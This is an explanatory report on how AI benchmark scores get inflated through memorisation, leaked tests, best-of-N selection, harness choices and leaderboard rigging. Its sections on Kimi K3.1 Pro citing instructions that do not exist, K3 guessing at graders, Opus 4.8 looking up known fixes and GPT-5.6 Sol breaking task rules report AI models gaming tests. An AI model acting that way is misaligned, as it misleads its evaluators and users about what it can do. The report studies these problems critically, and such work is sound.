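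GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic word problems that labs once cited in nearly every model launch. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, published in 2024 by Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, introduced a fresh version called GSM1k, with about 1,200 new problems that people wrote without help from AI. The researchers matched GSM8K's number of steps and size of answers, and checked that people solved old and new problems at similar rates. When they mixed one new problem with four old ones, people picked out the new one barely more often than chance.

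Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, and some model families scored lower at almost every size. The leading models' scores at the time hardly fell. Scores tended to fall further for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K problems (a squared rank correlation of 0.36). This suggests that memorisation was part of the cause, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

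This study is a good standard for later ones because its two tests were carefully matched, but its reassuring result is out of date. Labs did far less reinforcement learning in 2024 than they do now, and today's models would score near the maximum on either test.

### Small changes to coding tasks

The coding benchmark DeepSWE should be hard to memorise. According to Epoch AI, its 113 tasks were written from scratch and were never added to the public projects they concern, and agents work on them without internet access. But Datacurve's *DeepSWE* page lets anyone download the tasks, so they can still end up in training data.

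In October 2026, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks and updates the solutions and tests to match. One change, for example, requires lowercase filenames. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, report that such changes sharply lowered many agents' scores. They reran the comparison themselves on two open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download:

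| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 75.8% | 83.8% |
| Altered tasks | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Fall in points | 13.3 | 15.8 |

Each model made four attempts at every original task and two at every altered one. If all the attempts were independent, the margin of error on each drop would be about eight points, so chance is unlikely to explain either drop. However, repeated attempts at the same task aren't independent, and the difference between the two drops is far too small to distinguish from chance.

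Extra difficulty is harder to rule out as a cause of the lower scores. A filename rule adds little work, but changing the starting code might add a lot. Both models in the rerun were recent and both scored lower, so there was no unprepared model for comparison to measure how much harder the altered tasks were.

In *RealSWE*, Lee (2026) reworded 381 tasks from two SWE-bench tests to resemble the shorter requests that programmers actually type. The bugs and their fixes stayed the same, but the success rates of seven models fell by an average of 6.4 points. Much of the drop probably came from missing information. Telling the models what the program should do, and why, made a significant difference, while casual or formal wording mattered little. A person given the shorter requests would also have had less information to work with.

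If MaxxBench's changes made its tasks harder by the same amount, the added difficulty would leave about seven points of DeepSeek's fall and nine of Kimi's unexplained. This estimate is rough because Lee removed information, while MaxxBench changed what the model has to do. Still, some score inflation seems likely. A model that ignores a clearly stated filename rule because it remembers a different task has a real fault that a user would notice.

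Kimi K3.1 Pro still outscored DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the altered tasks, but its lead shrank from 8.0 points to 5.5. Hardt's argument that rankings can stay the same even when scores are inflated holds for this pair.

### Rules that the instructions never mentioned

A model can also memorise what a grader checks. Terminal-Bench gives the model a task's instructions but not its automatic tests. If a test enforces a rule that the instructions leave out, the model has no legitimate way to learn the rule, though it might guess it.

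Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research looked for hidden rules in the reasoning of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Qin and colleagues' account of their November 2026 report, the model stated hidden rules as if they were part of its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. Schaeffer and Räuker also edited a task file to contradict one of the hidden rules, and K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule. This is their most convincing evidence, because a model that had worked out the rule from the task should have stopped following it when the task changed.

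Qin and colleagues ran their own version on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a 2026 update in which the benchmark's makers fixed some tasks and removed others that had become too easy. Each model tried each task once. An automatic judge looked for cases where a model stated a hidden rule that appeared in neither the instructions nor anything it had read while working. K3.1 Pro stated at least one such rule on 9 of 63 tasks, and K3 did so on 1 of 63. If the models were equally prone to this, a split at least that uneven would happen less than 2% of the time.

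In a second experiment, the researchers wrote the opening of each model's reasoning so that the model would continue by listing the instructions it had received. K3.1 Pro included hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, and K3 on six. One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and didn't specify how high or low each voice could go. K3.1 Pro listed vocal ranges for all four parts, the same ones that the hidden test checks.

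Someone trained in music could have guessed sensible ranges, so that example is weaker than it looks. K3's six tasks roughly indicate how often guesses or judge errors produce a match. A second example, from an ordinary run, is harder to explain as a guess. While calculating a measurement of radioactivity in food, K3.1 Pro identified a physical reason to apply an extra correction. It left the correction out, citing an instruction that didn't exist, and submitted an answer that the hidden test accepts.

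There is good evidence that Moonshot's models spend a lot of time guessing what graders want. *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, by the biology company LatchBio, reports that K3's reasoning referred to a grader, a model answer or the way the test was made in about 61% of runs on LatchBio's own benchmarks, compared with 28% for Claude Sonnet 5. On one benchmark, K3 did this about as often when LatchBio had removed every mention of grading. But K3 stated a hidden rule on only one of 63 tasks, so guessing about graders probably doesn't explain why its successor did so on nine.

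LatchBio also found that runs with this kind of reasoning tended to score lower and used about four times as many tokens. Excessive reasoning about graders may therefore be a side effect of training on graded tasks, with no benefit on an unfamiliar test.

This evidence doesn't show how the rules got into K3.1 Pro. Moonshot might have deliberately trained on the benchmark's tasks, or it might have bought training environments that contained copies of them. The effect on the model's score is also unclear. The hidden rules could have added at most 14 points on that set, and fewer if the model would have passed any of the nine tasks without them.

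### Test questions recited word for word

The clearest evidence of leakage comes from base models, which have been pre-trained but not trained further to act as assistants. A base model continues the text it is given. Testers usually show it a few solved problems followed by an unsolved one, and stop it once it has answered. If they don't stop it, it keeps writing new problems in the same format.

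Qin and colleagues had four public base models keep generating in this way on 20 benchmarks, then searched the extra problems they produced for items from the same benchmark's test set. The researchers ignored anything already in the prompt. An item counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question, all the answer options and the correct answer exactly, apart from capitalization and spacing. For coding problems, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, not just write a program that worked.

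After solving one problem from HumanEval, an old set of short programming exercises, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four in their original order, including the misspelling "examble". After one question from OpenBookQA, a school science test, it wrote 15 more, 14 of which exactly matched the next items in the test.

The researchers then recalculated each model's average score, marking every leaked item wrong:

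| Base model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | OpenBookQA leaked | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.4% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 4.4% | 0% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 5.1% | 0% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 9.1% | 0.8% | 0% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

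ERNIE drops from first place to last. The low figures for DeepSeek and Tencent suggest that a lab can keep most of this material out, even though these tests have been on the web for years.

Qin and colleagues don't treat matches on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, as evidence of leakage. The test consists of paired sentences that differ by one word, so a model that has seen one sentence can write the other without having memorised it. All four models reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of the test.

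ERNIE almost certainly trained on these tests, but it is less clear how much this raised its scores. Marking every item it recited as wrong cuts its GSM8K score from 91.21% to 17.21%, but this assumes that the model couldn't have solved any of those problems by itself. The published figures imply that it correctly answered about 86% of the problems it didn't recite, compared with about 92% of those it did. On OpenBookQA, the equivalent figures are about 97% and 99%.

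Taken at face value, this means that leakage added about five points, not 74, to ERNIE's GSM8K score. The true figure could be higher, since the model may have memorised problems that it never wrote out, which would also inflate its score. Even so, the adjusted averages are closer to a worst case than to an estimate of ability, and ERNIE's fall to last place depends on that harsh rule.

Comparing leaked items with unleaked ones can also mislead in the opposite direction. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who found that models did far better on the coding problems that most resembled their training data than on those that least resembled it. Memorisation could explain some of that difference, but problems that appear often on the web may also be easier.

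### Looking up the answer during the test

A model can find an answer during a test instead of remembering it. Many coding benchmarks use real bugs that programmers have already fixed, so the fix is on the web and sometimes in the project's own records. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Naman Jain of the coding-tool company Cursor, measures how much this affects scores. Cursor has its own model, Composer.

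Jain had an AI system read 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting. The system classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved the known fix. Jain then reran the test with the project's history removed and internet access limited to sites needed for installing software. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

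Scores fell less on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. Opus 4.8 lost 9.1 points and Composer 2.5 lost 7.5, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 lost one to four, depending on the reasoning setting. A ranking based on the open version of the test would therefore favour models more inclined to look for the answer.

This comparison avoids the main weakness of altered tests, because the bugs and the grading stay the same. But blocking the internet also removes legitimate help, such as a software library's manual, so some of the drop may not come from copying. Jain also saw more attempts to find the answers when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

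Cursor has an interest in this result because it promotes CursorBench, whose tasks come from private code. But its own model's score fell the most on SWE-Bench Pro, which is an unflattering finding for the company. The makers of SWE-bench have since removed the records of future fixes from their test files, but the fixes are still on the web.

Jain's figures also show that marking every leaked item wrong can badly underestimate a model's ability. Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%, but it had looked up the answers in 63% of its successes. Marking those wrong would have lowered its score to about 32%. When it had to fix the bugs without looking up the answers, it scored 73.0%, so it evidently could solve most of the problems it had looked up, although it may have remembered some of the fixes from training.

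### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly because models had memorised fixes. It had created this 500-task version in 2024 by having three engineers check each candidate task from the original SWE-bench. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for abandoning it, which affect scores in opposite directions.

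Many of the tests were faulty. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI found serious problems in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the instructions never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for, which makes models look worse than they are.

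That comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task and failed all of these would score 83.6%. The best reported score had risen slowly from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so it was already close to the highest score a model could earn without passing faulty tasks.

The other reason was memorisation, which makes models look better than they are. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these involved Django, a popular tool for building websites. Its tests required a new setting called "edit_only" that the instructions didn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of Django.

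OpenAI then had GPT-5 question a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark, using up to 15 rounds of prompts to find out what they remembered. Each model could reproduce details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task after seeing a fragment of its description, and Gemini gave the fix for another from little more than its identification number. GPT-5 had the correct answers while it asked the questions, so OpenAI used a second judge, and then people, to check that it hadn't revealed them.

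A model could have learned much of this from the projects themselves without seeing the benchmark, so these examples aren't evidence that a lab deliberately trained on SWE-bench. The fix that Gemini recited, for instance, has been part of Django for years. The source hardly matters for the test, though, since a model that remembers the fix doesn't have to find the bug.

OpenAI published examples of memorisation but didn't report how many tasks each model had memorised or compare the scores with results on matched new tasks. Its conclusion that rising scores "no longer reflect meaningful improvements" in real software work therefore goes further than its evidence. The audit justifies retiring the test, but it doesn't show how much memorisation raised the 80.9-point score.

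### Why a harder test proves less

When companies replace an old benchmark, they usually make the new one harder, and scores fall. It is tempting to read this as proof that the old scores were inflated. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives scores for eight models on two versions of a coding benchmark that grades whether a project's maintainers would accept the code:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
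|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The scores fell unevenly, which looks suspicious. Opus 5.5 kept more than four-fifths of its score, while Kimi K3 kept two-fifths, and SWE-2 dropped from third place to sixth. If the extra difficulty had lowered every model's score by nine points, the rest of Kimi K3's fall would mean that its original score was inflated.

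There is no reason to expect extra difficulty to lower every model's score by the same amount. The reference solutions in version 2.0 change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1. Version 2.0 also has 43% more requirements that a solution must meet to get any credit. Many of them concern thoroughness, such as noticing that the bug described in the request also occurs elsewhere in the program and fixing both.

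Suppose two models each score 50% on the old test, without gaming it, by fixing the reported bug in half of the tasks. The new test also requires them to find the second copy of the bug. The first model does so in 90% of the tasks where it fixed the first copy, and the second model in only 50%. Their scores therefore fall to 45% and 25%, drops of five and 25 points. The drops differ only because the first model is better at finding the second copy, which the old test didn't check.

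Gaming could produce the same table. If the makers of the lower-ranked models had trained them heavily on tasks like those in version 1.1, those models would also lose more on version 2.0. Running some older models, released before version 1.1, on both versions would help distinguish the two explanations. If the drops in their scores varied just as widely, preparation for version 1.1 couldn't be the reason.

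Choosing tasks because current models fail them makes comparisons even less reliable. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested seven models on 100 coding tasks chosen to be difficult for current frontier models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored between 32% and 34%, less than half of its 75.8% on the DeepSWE tasks. Selecting tasks this way lowers models' scores even if their scores elsewhere aren't inflated, so the gap between the two benchmarks doesn't measure inflation. The test is still useful for separating strong models from weaker ones, since its results ranged over 35 points.

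### Closed models are harder to catch

The most damaging findings in this section concern Chinese companies that let anyone download their models. Outsiders can't examine the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the same way, so the findings don't show that the Chinese companies game benchmarks more than those three do.

A researcher needs access to a base model to check whether it recites test items, but the leading American labs generally sell access only to the finished assistant. Looking for hidden rules requires the model's full reasoning, which those labs often replace with a summary. OpenAI could quote GPT-5.2's reasoning about Django because it owns the model, but an outside researcher would probably have seen only that the model passed a task it should have failed.

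OpenAI's questioning of Claude and Gemini shows that outsiders can sometimes detect memorisation in closed models. If patient questioning gets a model to recite a fix, that is good evidence that it memorised the fix. Failing to get a recitation is much weaker evidence that it didn't, because labs train their assistants to answer questions rather than continue documents, and some train them not to repeat copyrighted text.

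Fresh and altered tests work on any model a researcher can pay to use, and they are the fairest way to compare open and closed models. However, a test is no longer fresh once the closed models' owners have received its questions. Labs with closed models could also run the recitation experiment on their own base models and publish the percentages. Qin and colleagues want such reports to become standard practice. A lab could publish one without releasing its model or revealing anything else about its training data.

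## How much scores rise by choosing among models, settings and results

A lab can raise its score without extra training by testing several versions of a model, or one version under several settings, and publishing only the highest result. That result will usually overstate the model's ability, because the highest score tends to reflect luck as well as ability.

### Publishing the best of ten results

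Suppose a model can solve 70% of all tasks of a certain kind, and a benchmark contains 500 of them. The model will rarely score exactly 70%, since it may get an unusually easy set of tasks or simply have a good run. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this luck, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.0205, or about two points.

Suppose the lab tests ten equally good versions, and luck affects each one independently. Their scores will scatter around 70% in a bell curve. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the middle, so the lab can expect to publish a score of about 73.2%, even though no version can really solve more than 70% of such tasks.

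In practice, every version takes the same 500 tasks, which makes the gain from picking the highest score smaller. If the tasks happen to suit this family of models, all ten scores rise together, which adds nothing to that gain. Suppose every version always solves the same 300 tasks, never solves another 100, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 100. The expected score is still 70%, but only the last 100 tasks can make the versions' scores differ, so the standard error falls from two points to one.

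| Equally good versions tested | Expected excess in the best score, independent luck | Expected excess if only 100 tasks vary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 10 | 3.2 points | 1.5 points |
| 27 | 4.1 points | 2.0 points |
| 100 | 5.1 points | 2.5 points |

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) measured how much scores vary between runs on the same tasks, using 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified by three models in two harnesses. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make output as repeatable as possible. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten runs of one unchanged model would be about 2.3 points above its average score. By comparison, the best reported score on the benchmark rose by only six points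 in the last six months that OpenAI used it.

Versions usually differ in ability, and a lab has good reason to release the best one. Suppose real ability and luck each vary across the ten versions with a standard deviation of two points. The winner will score about 4.4 points above the average version, with about half of that lead due to ability and half to luck. The lab can remove the half due to luck by testing the winner again on tasks that played no part in the choice and publishing only the second score.

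### The 27 versions before Llama 4

The luck in each version's score is closer to independent on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, because each version gets different prompts from different people. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined the site's records from January 2024 to April 2025, covering two million votes and 243 models from 42 companies and institutes. It found that the site let some companies test unreleased versions privately and publish only the one they chose.

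The researchers collected battles on the site between January and March 2025 and identified 27 private versions that Meta tested shortly before releasing Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's image leaderboard. The researchers found none from academic labs, which may not have known that private testing was possible.

The researchers couldn't see how Meta's private versions had scored, so they estimated the advantage by simulation. The simulated versions had an average rating of 1200, and the researchers recorded the highest rating as the number of versions grew. The paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 50 points from 20 versions in one place and about 100 points from ten in another. On the Arena's scale, a model rated 50 points above another should win about 57% of votes between them, and one rated 100 points above should win about 64%.

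The researchers also submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, to the real site without telling the operators. The copies were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The margin of error on each rating was about 21 points, so a 17-point gap is not unusual. If those are the customary 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would be rated about 22 points too high. That would raise its expected share of votes against an equal rival only from 50% to 53%, but it could move the model up several places on a crowded leaderboard.

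Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, got ratings of 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. Some of that gap probably reflects a real preference among voters for the higher-rated version.

A lab that tests more versions also collects more user prompts, which it can train on. In one of the researchers' experiments, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, an automatic test built from Arena prompts. The added data did little to improve the model's results on the other tasks they tried.

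Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies that benefited, and they began the study after noticing that Cohere's model was getting few votes. They disclosed this conflict of interest, which doesn't much affect the count of private versions but is a reason for someone else to repeat the simulation, particularly since the paper reports two different results for it.

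The site's operators had responded to complaints about Llama 4 earlier that April, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. They said that Meta should have made clearer that the version on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They released more than 2,000 of that version's contests for inspection, added the version that people could download, and promised to update their policies so that evaluations would be fair and reproducible. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to go further by publishing every score permanently, including those of private versions, and setting a public limit on private testing, such as three versions at a time. A company could still test 27 versions under a ban on withdrawing scores, but readers would see all 27 results.

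In an interview with Patel, *Mark Zuckerberg*, Zuckerberg said that his team could easily tune a version of Llama 4 to top the leaderboard, and that the released version, then ranked 35th, had "no tuning for that at all". The gap between first place and 35th is probably much larger than luck among equal versions could explain. Zuckerberg also said that optimising too much for leaderboards like this one had led Meta astray, because it hadn't produced the best product, the most usage or the best user feedback. His admission is useful because he was describing harm to his own product, though he gave no figures.

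### More memory and more effort

After choosing a model, a lab still has to choose the computer to test it on. Coding agents install and run software as they work, which takes memory. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Some testers shut down a container as soon as it exceeds the recommended amount, while the service used for the official leaderboard tolerates brief excesses.

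*Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) describes an experiment Anthropic ran after noticing that its scores didn't match the official ones. Anthropic tested the same Claude model in the same harness at six resource levels, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit. With no limit, the model solved about five more of the 89 tasks than under strict enforcement, a gain of six percentage points.

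Giving the model up to three times the recommended memory mainly prevented crashes. The success rate hardly changed, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. With more memory than that, the model could use methods that the tighter limits had ruled out. In one statistics task, for example, some models start by installing a large collection of standard packages, which exhausts a small memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need much less. The memory limit therefore affects whether the benchmark favours models that use little memory or models that make good use of a lot.

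The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 tasks. Anthropic recommends treating leads of less than three points with scepticism until the testers have documented and matched their set-ups. Some tests also use different sets of tasks. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks because of technical problems. A model that scored 70% on those 477 could have scored anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500.

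The amount of reasoning a model does before answering can affect its score more than memory does. Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57 points on its index of combined benchmarks at the highest effort setting and 43 at the lowest. Customers can pay for the highest setting too, so reporting its score isn't gaming. But on the model's launch page, OpenAI reports "the maximum at any effort", so different scores in one column may come from different settings. Customers can't buy a model that performs as the whole column describes, because they have to pick a setting before knowing which one will work best.

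Reporting the highest score also creates a small best-of-N problem. When the foundation behind the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games tested Astra with OpenAI's harness, the model scored 99.9% at "high" effort, 98.6% at "max", and between 96.7% and 98.4% at the other four settings. There is no obvious reason for more effort to lower the score, so the difference is probably luck, and choosing the best of six runs may have raised the headline figure by about a point.

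### The GPT-6 launch figures

A bigger dispute about that launch, in September 2026, concerned the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness, far above its best score in the standard one.

The two harnesses differ mainly in what information the model keeps between moves. The standard harness gives the model a record of its moves and any notes it kept, but discards its private reasoning after every move. An earlier version of that harness also dropped the oldest moves when the record got too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes a harness that keeps the reasoning and summarizes the oldest material instead of deleting it. With these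 changes, the score of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI argues that people should test a model with the settings its maker recommends, since those are the ones that ChatGPT and its coding tool use. ARC Prize wants every model to play through the same minimal interface, so that differences in score come from the models. Both are sensible, and ARC Prize now publishes both results. The trouble is that OpenAI's launch table put Astra's score from one harness beside Sol's score from the other:

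| Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for both | 7.8% | 62.7% | 54.9 points |
| OpenAI's for both | 38.3% (public games only) | 99.9% | about 62 points |
| As in the launch table: standard for Sol, OpenAI's for Astra | 7.8% | 99.9% | 92.1 points |

The middle row is a rough comparison because the two models played different sets of games. Still, the improvement was very large by any method, and the launch table overstated it by at least 30 points. A footnote named Astra's harness but didn't mention that Sol had used a different one. The press repeated the comparison widely. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet had repeated it without the caveat, and notes that any developer can use the settings in OpenAI's harness.

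Other rows of the table also mixed set-ups. For a coding benchmark, OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid unnecessary files and produce clean code that a project could accept. The company said that the instruction resembled one in its coding tool and that it hadn't optimised the wording for the test. The rivals' scores in the same row may still have come from runs without such an instruction.

OpenAI also kept changing the table after publishing it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page. Astra's listed hallucination rate, the share of cases in which it made things up on an internal test, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, the listed score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, rose to 83%, and later returned to 87.8%. These FrontierMath scores all correspond to whole numbers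 of problems out of 41. If the test has 41 problems, the drop from 87.8% to 78% is a difference of four problems.

Some changes made OpenAI's new model look worse by comparison. Two of Anthropic's scores on a health benchmark went up, and Sol's score on a hacking test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, which narrowed Astra's lead. OpenAI told Forlini that the higher figure came from a level of reasoning that customers couldn't buy, and the page later returned to 5.5%. The company said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available models perform, and that most evaluations have a few points of noise.

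Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, suspected that the company might be rerunning tests under different conditions to get better numbers. They noted that the technical report didn't give the number of items in the hallucination test. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by the changes, because the model and the test settings are usually still changing in the last days before a launch. The archived copies are consistent with either explanation. A list of every run, with its settings and the reason it was replaced, would show whether a new score was a correction or a lucky rerun. Chen would like companies to report at least what they changed.

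### Which tests to train on

Many leaderboards combine results from dozens of tests into one ranking. A developer willing to train on test answers must choose which tests to leak into training, and the rule for combining results determines how many it needs to raise its rank.

Suppose a leaderboard averages five tests. Model A scores 80% on each. Model B scores 78% on four of them and 30% on the fifth, for an average of 68.4%. If B's developer trains it on the answers to the fifth test and it scores 100%, its average rises to 82.4% and it takes first place. If the leaderboard instead counted how many tests each model wins, B would still lose four to one, and its developer would have to train it on the answers to three tests to win.

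Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, treat this as a problem from social choice theory, the study of voting rules. Each test is like a voter who ranks the models, and training on its answers is like bribing the voter to put one model first. The researchers calculated the smallest number of bribes that would bring each model to the top of two real leaderboards. One ranked 22 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and the other ranked 4,507 models on the 24 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. These are the numbers of tests that the median model would need:

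| Rule for combining results | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Match or beat every rival on at least half the tests | 29 | 12 |
| Average win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

The leaderboard calculates a model's average win rate by finding the share of models it matches or beats on each test, then averaging those shares. A model gets no extra credit for beating others by a wide margin, so one huge gain can't make up for many ordinary results. The leading models beat most of the others on most tests, and a challenger has to do the same.

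The calculation assumes that training on a test brings a perfect score and changes nothing else, which makes rigging look easier than it is. But strong models need to train on far fewer tests than the median model. When models are ranked by average score, three of the 22 on MMLU (14%) could have reached first place by training on five subjects or fewer. Gordienko and colleagues also prove that when models are ranked by average win rate, finding the smallest set of tests to train on is computationally hard in the worst case. Ordinary software solved the problem for both of these leaderboards, however, so this difficulty offers little protection in practice.

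With average win rate, however, adding or removing other models can swap the top two. Stanford's HELM suite first ranked models by win rate but used average scores for a new leaderboard in 2025, partly for this reason. A leaderboard's owner may reasonably prefer a stable ranking even though it is easier to rig, particularly when the test items are secret.

### What to count as a success

The tester also has to decide how to score an attempt that breaks the task's rules. METR (2026) faced this decision when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected rule-breaking more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

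METR reports a "50% time horizon". It first finds out how long each task takes a person, then estimates the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. A horizon of ten hours means that the model has an even chance on tasks that would take a person ten hours, not that it can run for ten hours, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. Sol's estimate depended almost entirely on the scoring rule:

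| How METR counted rule-breaking attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | outside the range where METR trusts its tasks |

The first method would give the right answer if the model could never have done those tasks properly, and the last would if it could always have done them, but neither is likely. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval in the second row is so wide.

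METR's standard method has the advantage that METR chose it before seeing Sol's results. If OpenAI could have picked a rule afterwards, it could have advertised a horizon more than 20 times longer from the same attempts. But choosing a rule in advance doesn't make the answer accurate, and METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks.

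## Whether gains made for one test carry over to others

Training for a benchmark does little harm if it also makes the model better at similar tasks. Critics of public scores, such as Sutskever, who compares models to an over-practised student, think little of the gain carries over. Defenders think much of it does, so training for a decent test also builds the skill it is meant to measure.

### A ratio for carry-over

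Carry-over compares a lab's gain on the test it targeted with its gain on other tests of the same construct:

carry-over = average gain on untargeted tests / gain on the targeted test

Suppose a lab buys practice tasks in the style of one terminal benchmark, and its model's score on that benchmark rises from 60% to 80%. On three other tests of terminal work, which nobody at the lab consulted, the model gains 14, 10 and 6 points, an average of 10. Carry-over is that average divided by the gain on the targeted benchmark, so here it is 10/20, or 0.5. If a point represents the same improvement on every test, half of the advertised gain is real improvement at terminal work and the other half is gaming. If carry-over were 1, the whole gain would be real improvement, whatever the lab's motive for the training.

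But a one-point gain rarely means the same thing on different tests. A model that already scores 95% can gain at most five more points, and on a very hard test, a much better model may still solve no additional tasks. Interpreting the ratio requires knowing how scores on the two tests move when nobody prepares for either. If better models usually gain six points on the second test for every ten on the first, genuine improvement would produce a carry-over ratio of 0.6. The experiments below lack that comparison, so ratios calculated from them are rough.

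### Training on one kind of task

Two recent experiments come from Surge AI, Heiner's employer. In the first, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, trained an open-weight Qwen model on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, web browsers and similar tools. They held back another 40 tasks from the same collection. A good result on those 40 can't show that the model learned a general skill, because they share the training tasks' tools, templates and style of grading. The researchers therefore also ran five outside benchmarks. Dividing each gain by the gain on the held-back tasks gives a carry-over figure:

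| Test | Before | After | Gain in points | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back office tasks | 10.0% | 27.5% | 17.5 | – |
| Toolathlon (using many tools) | 22.2% | 31.8% | 9.6 | 0.55 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service with tools) | 54.8% | 60.1% | 5.3 | 0.30 |
| BFCL-V4 (calling software functions) | 55.7% | 59.2% | 3.5 | 0.20 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 20.5% | 26.3% | 5.8 | 0.33 |
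| Terminal-Bench 2 (terminal work) | 44.9% | 47.7% | 2.8 | 0.16 |

The three tool-use benchmarks come closest to testing the skill that was trained. Their average gain is 6.1 points, a carry-over of about 0.35. A company that advertised the 17.5-point gain as progress in tool use would have overstated that progress nearly threefold.

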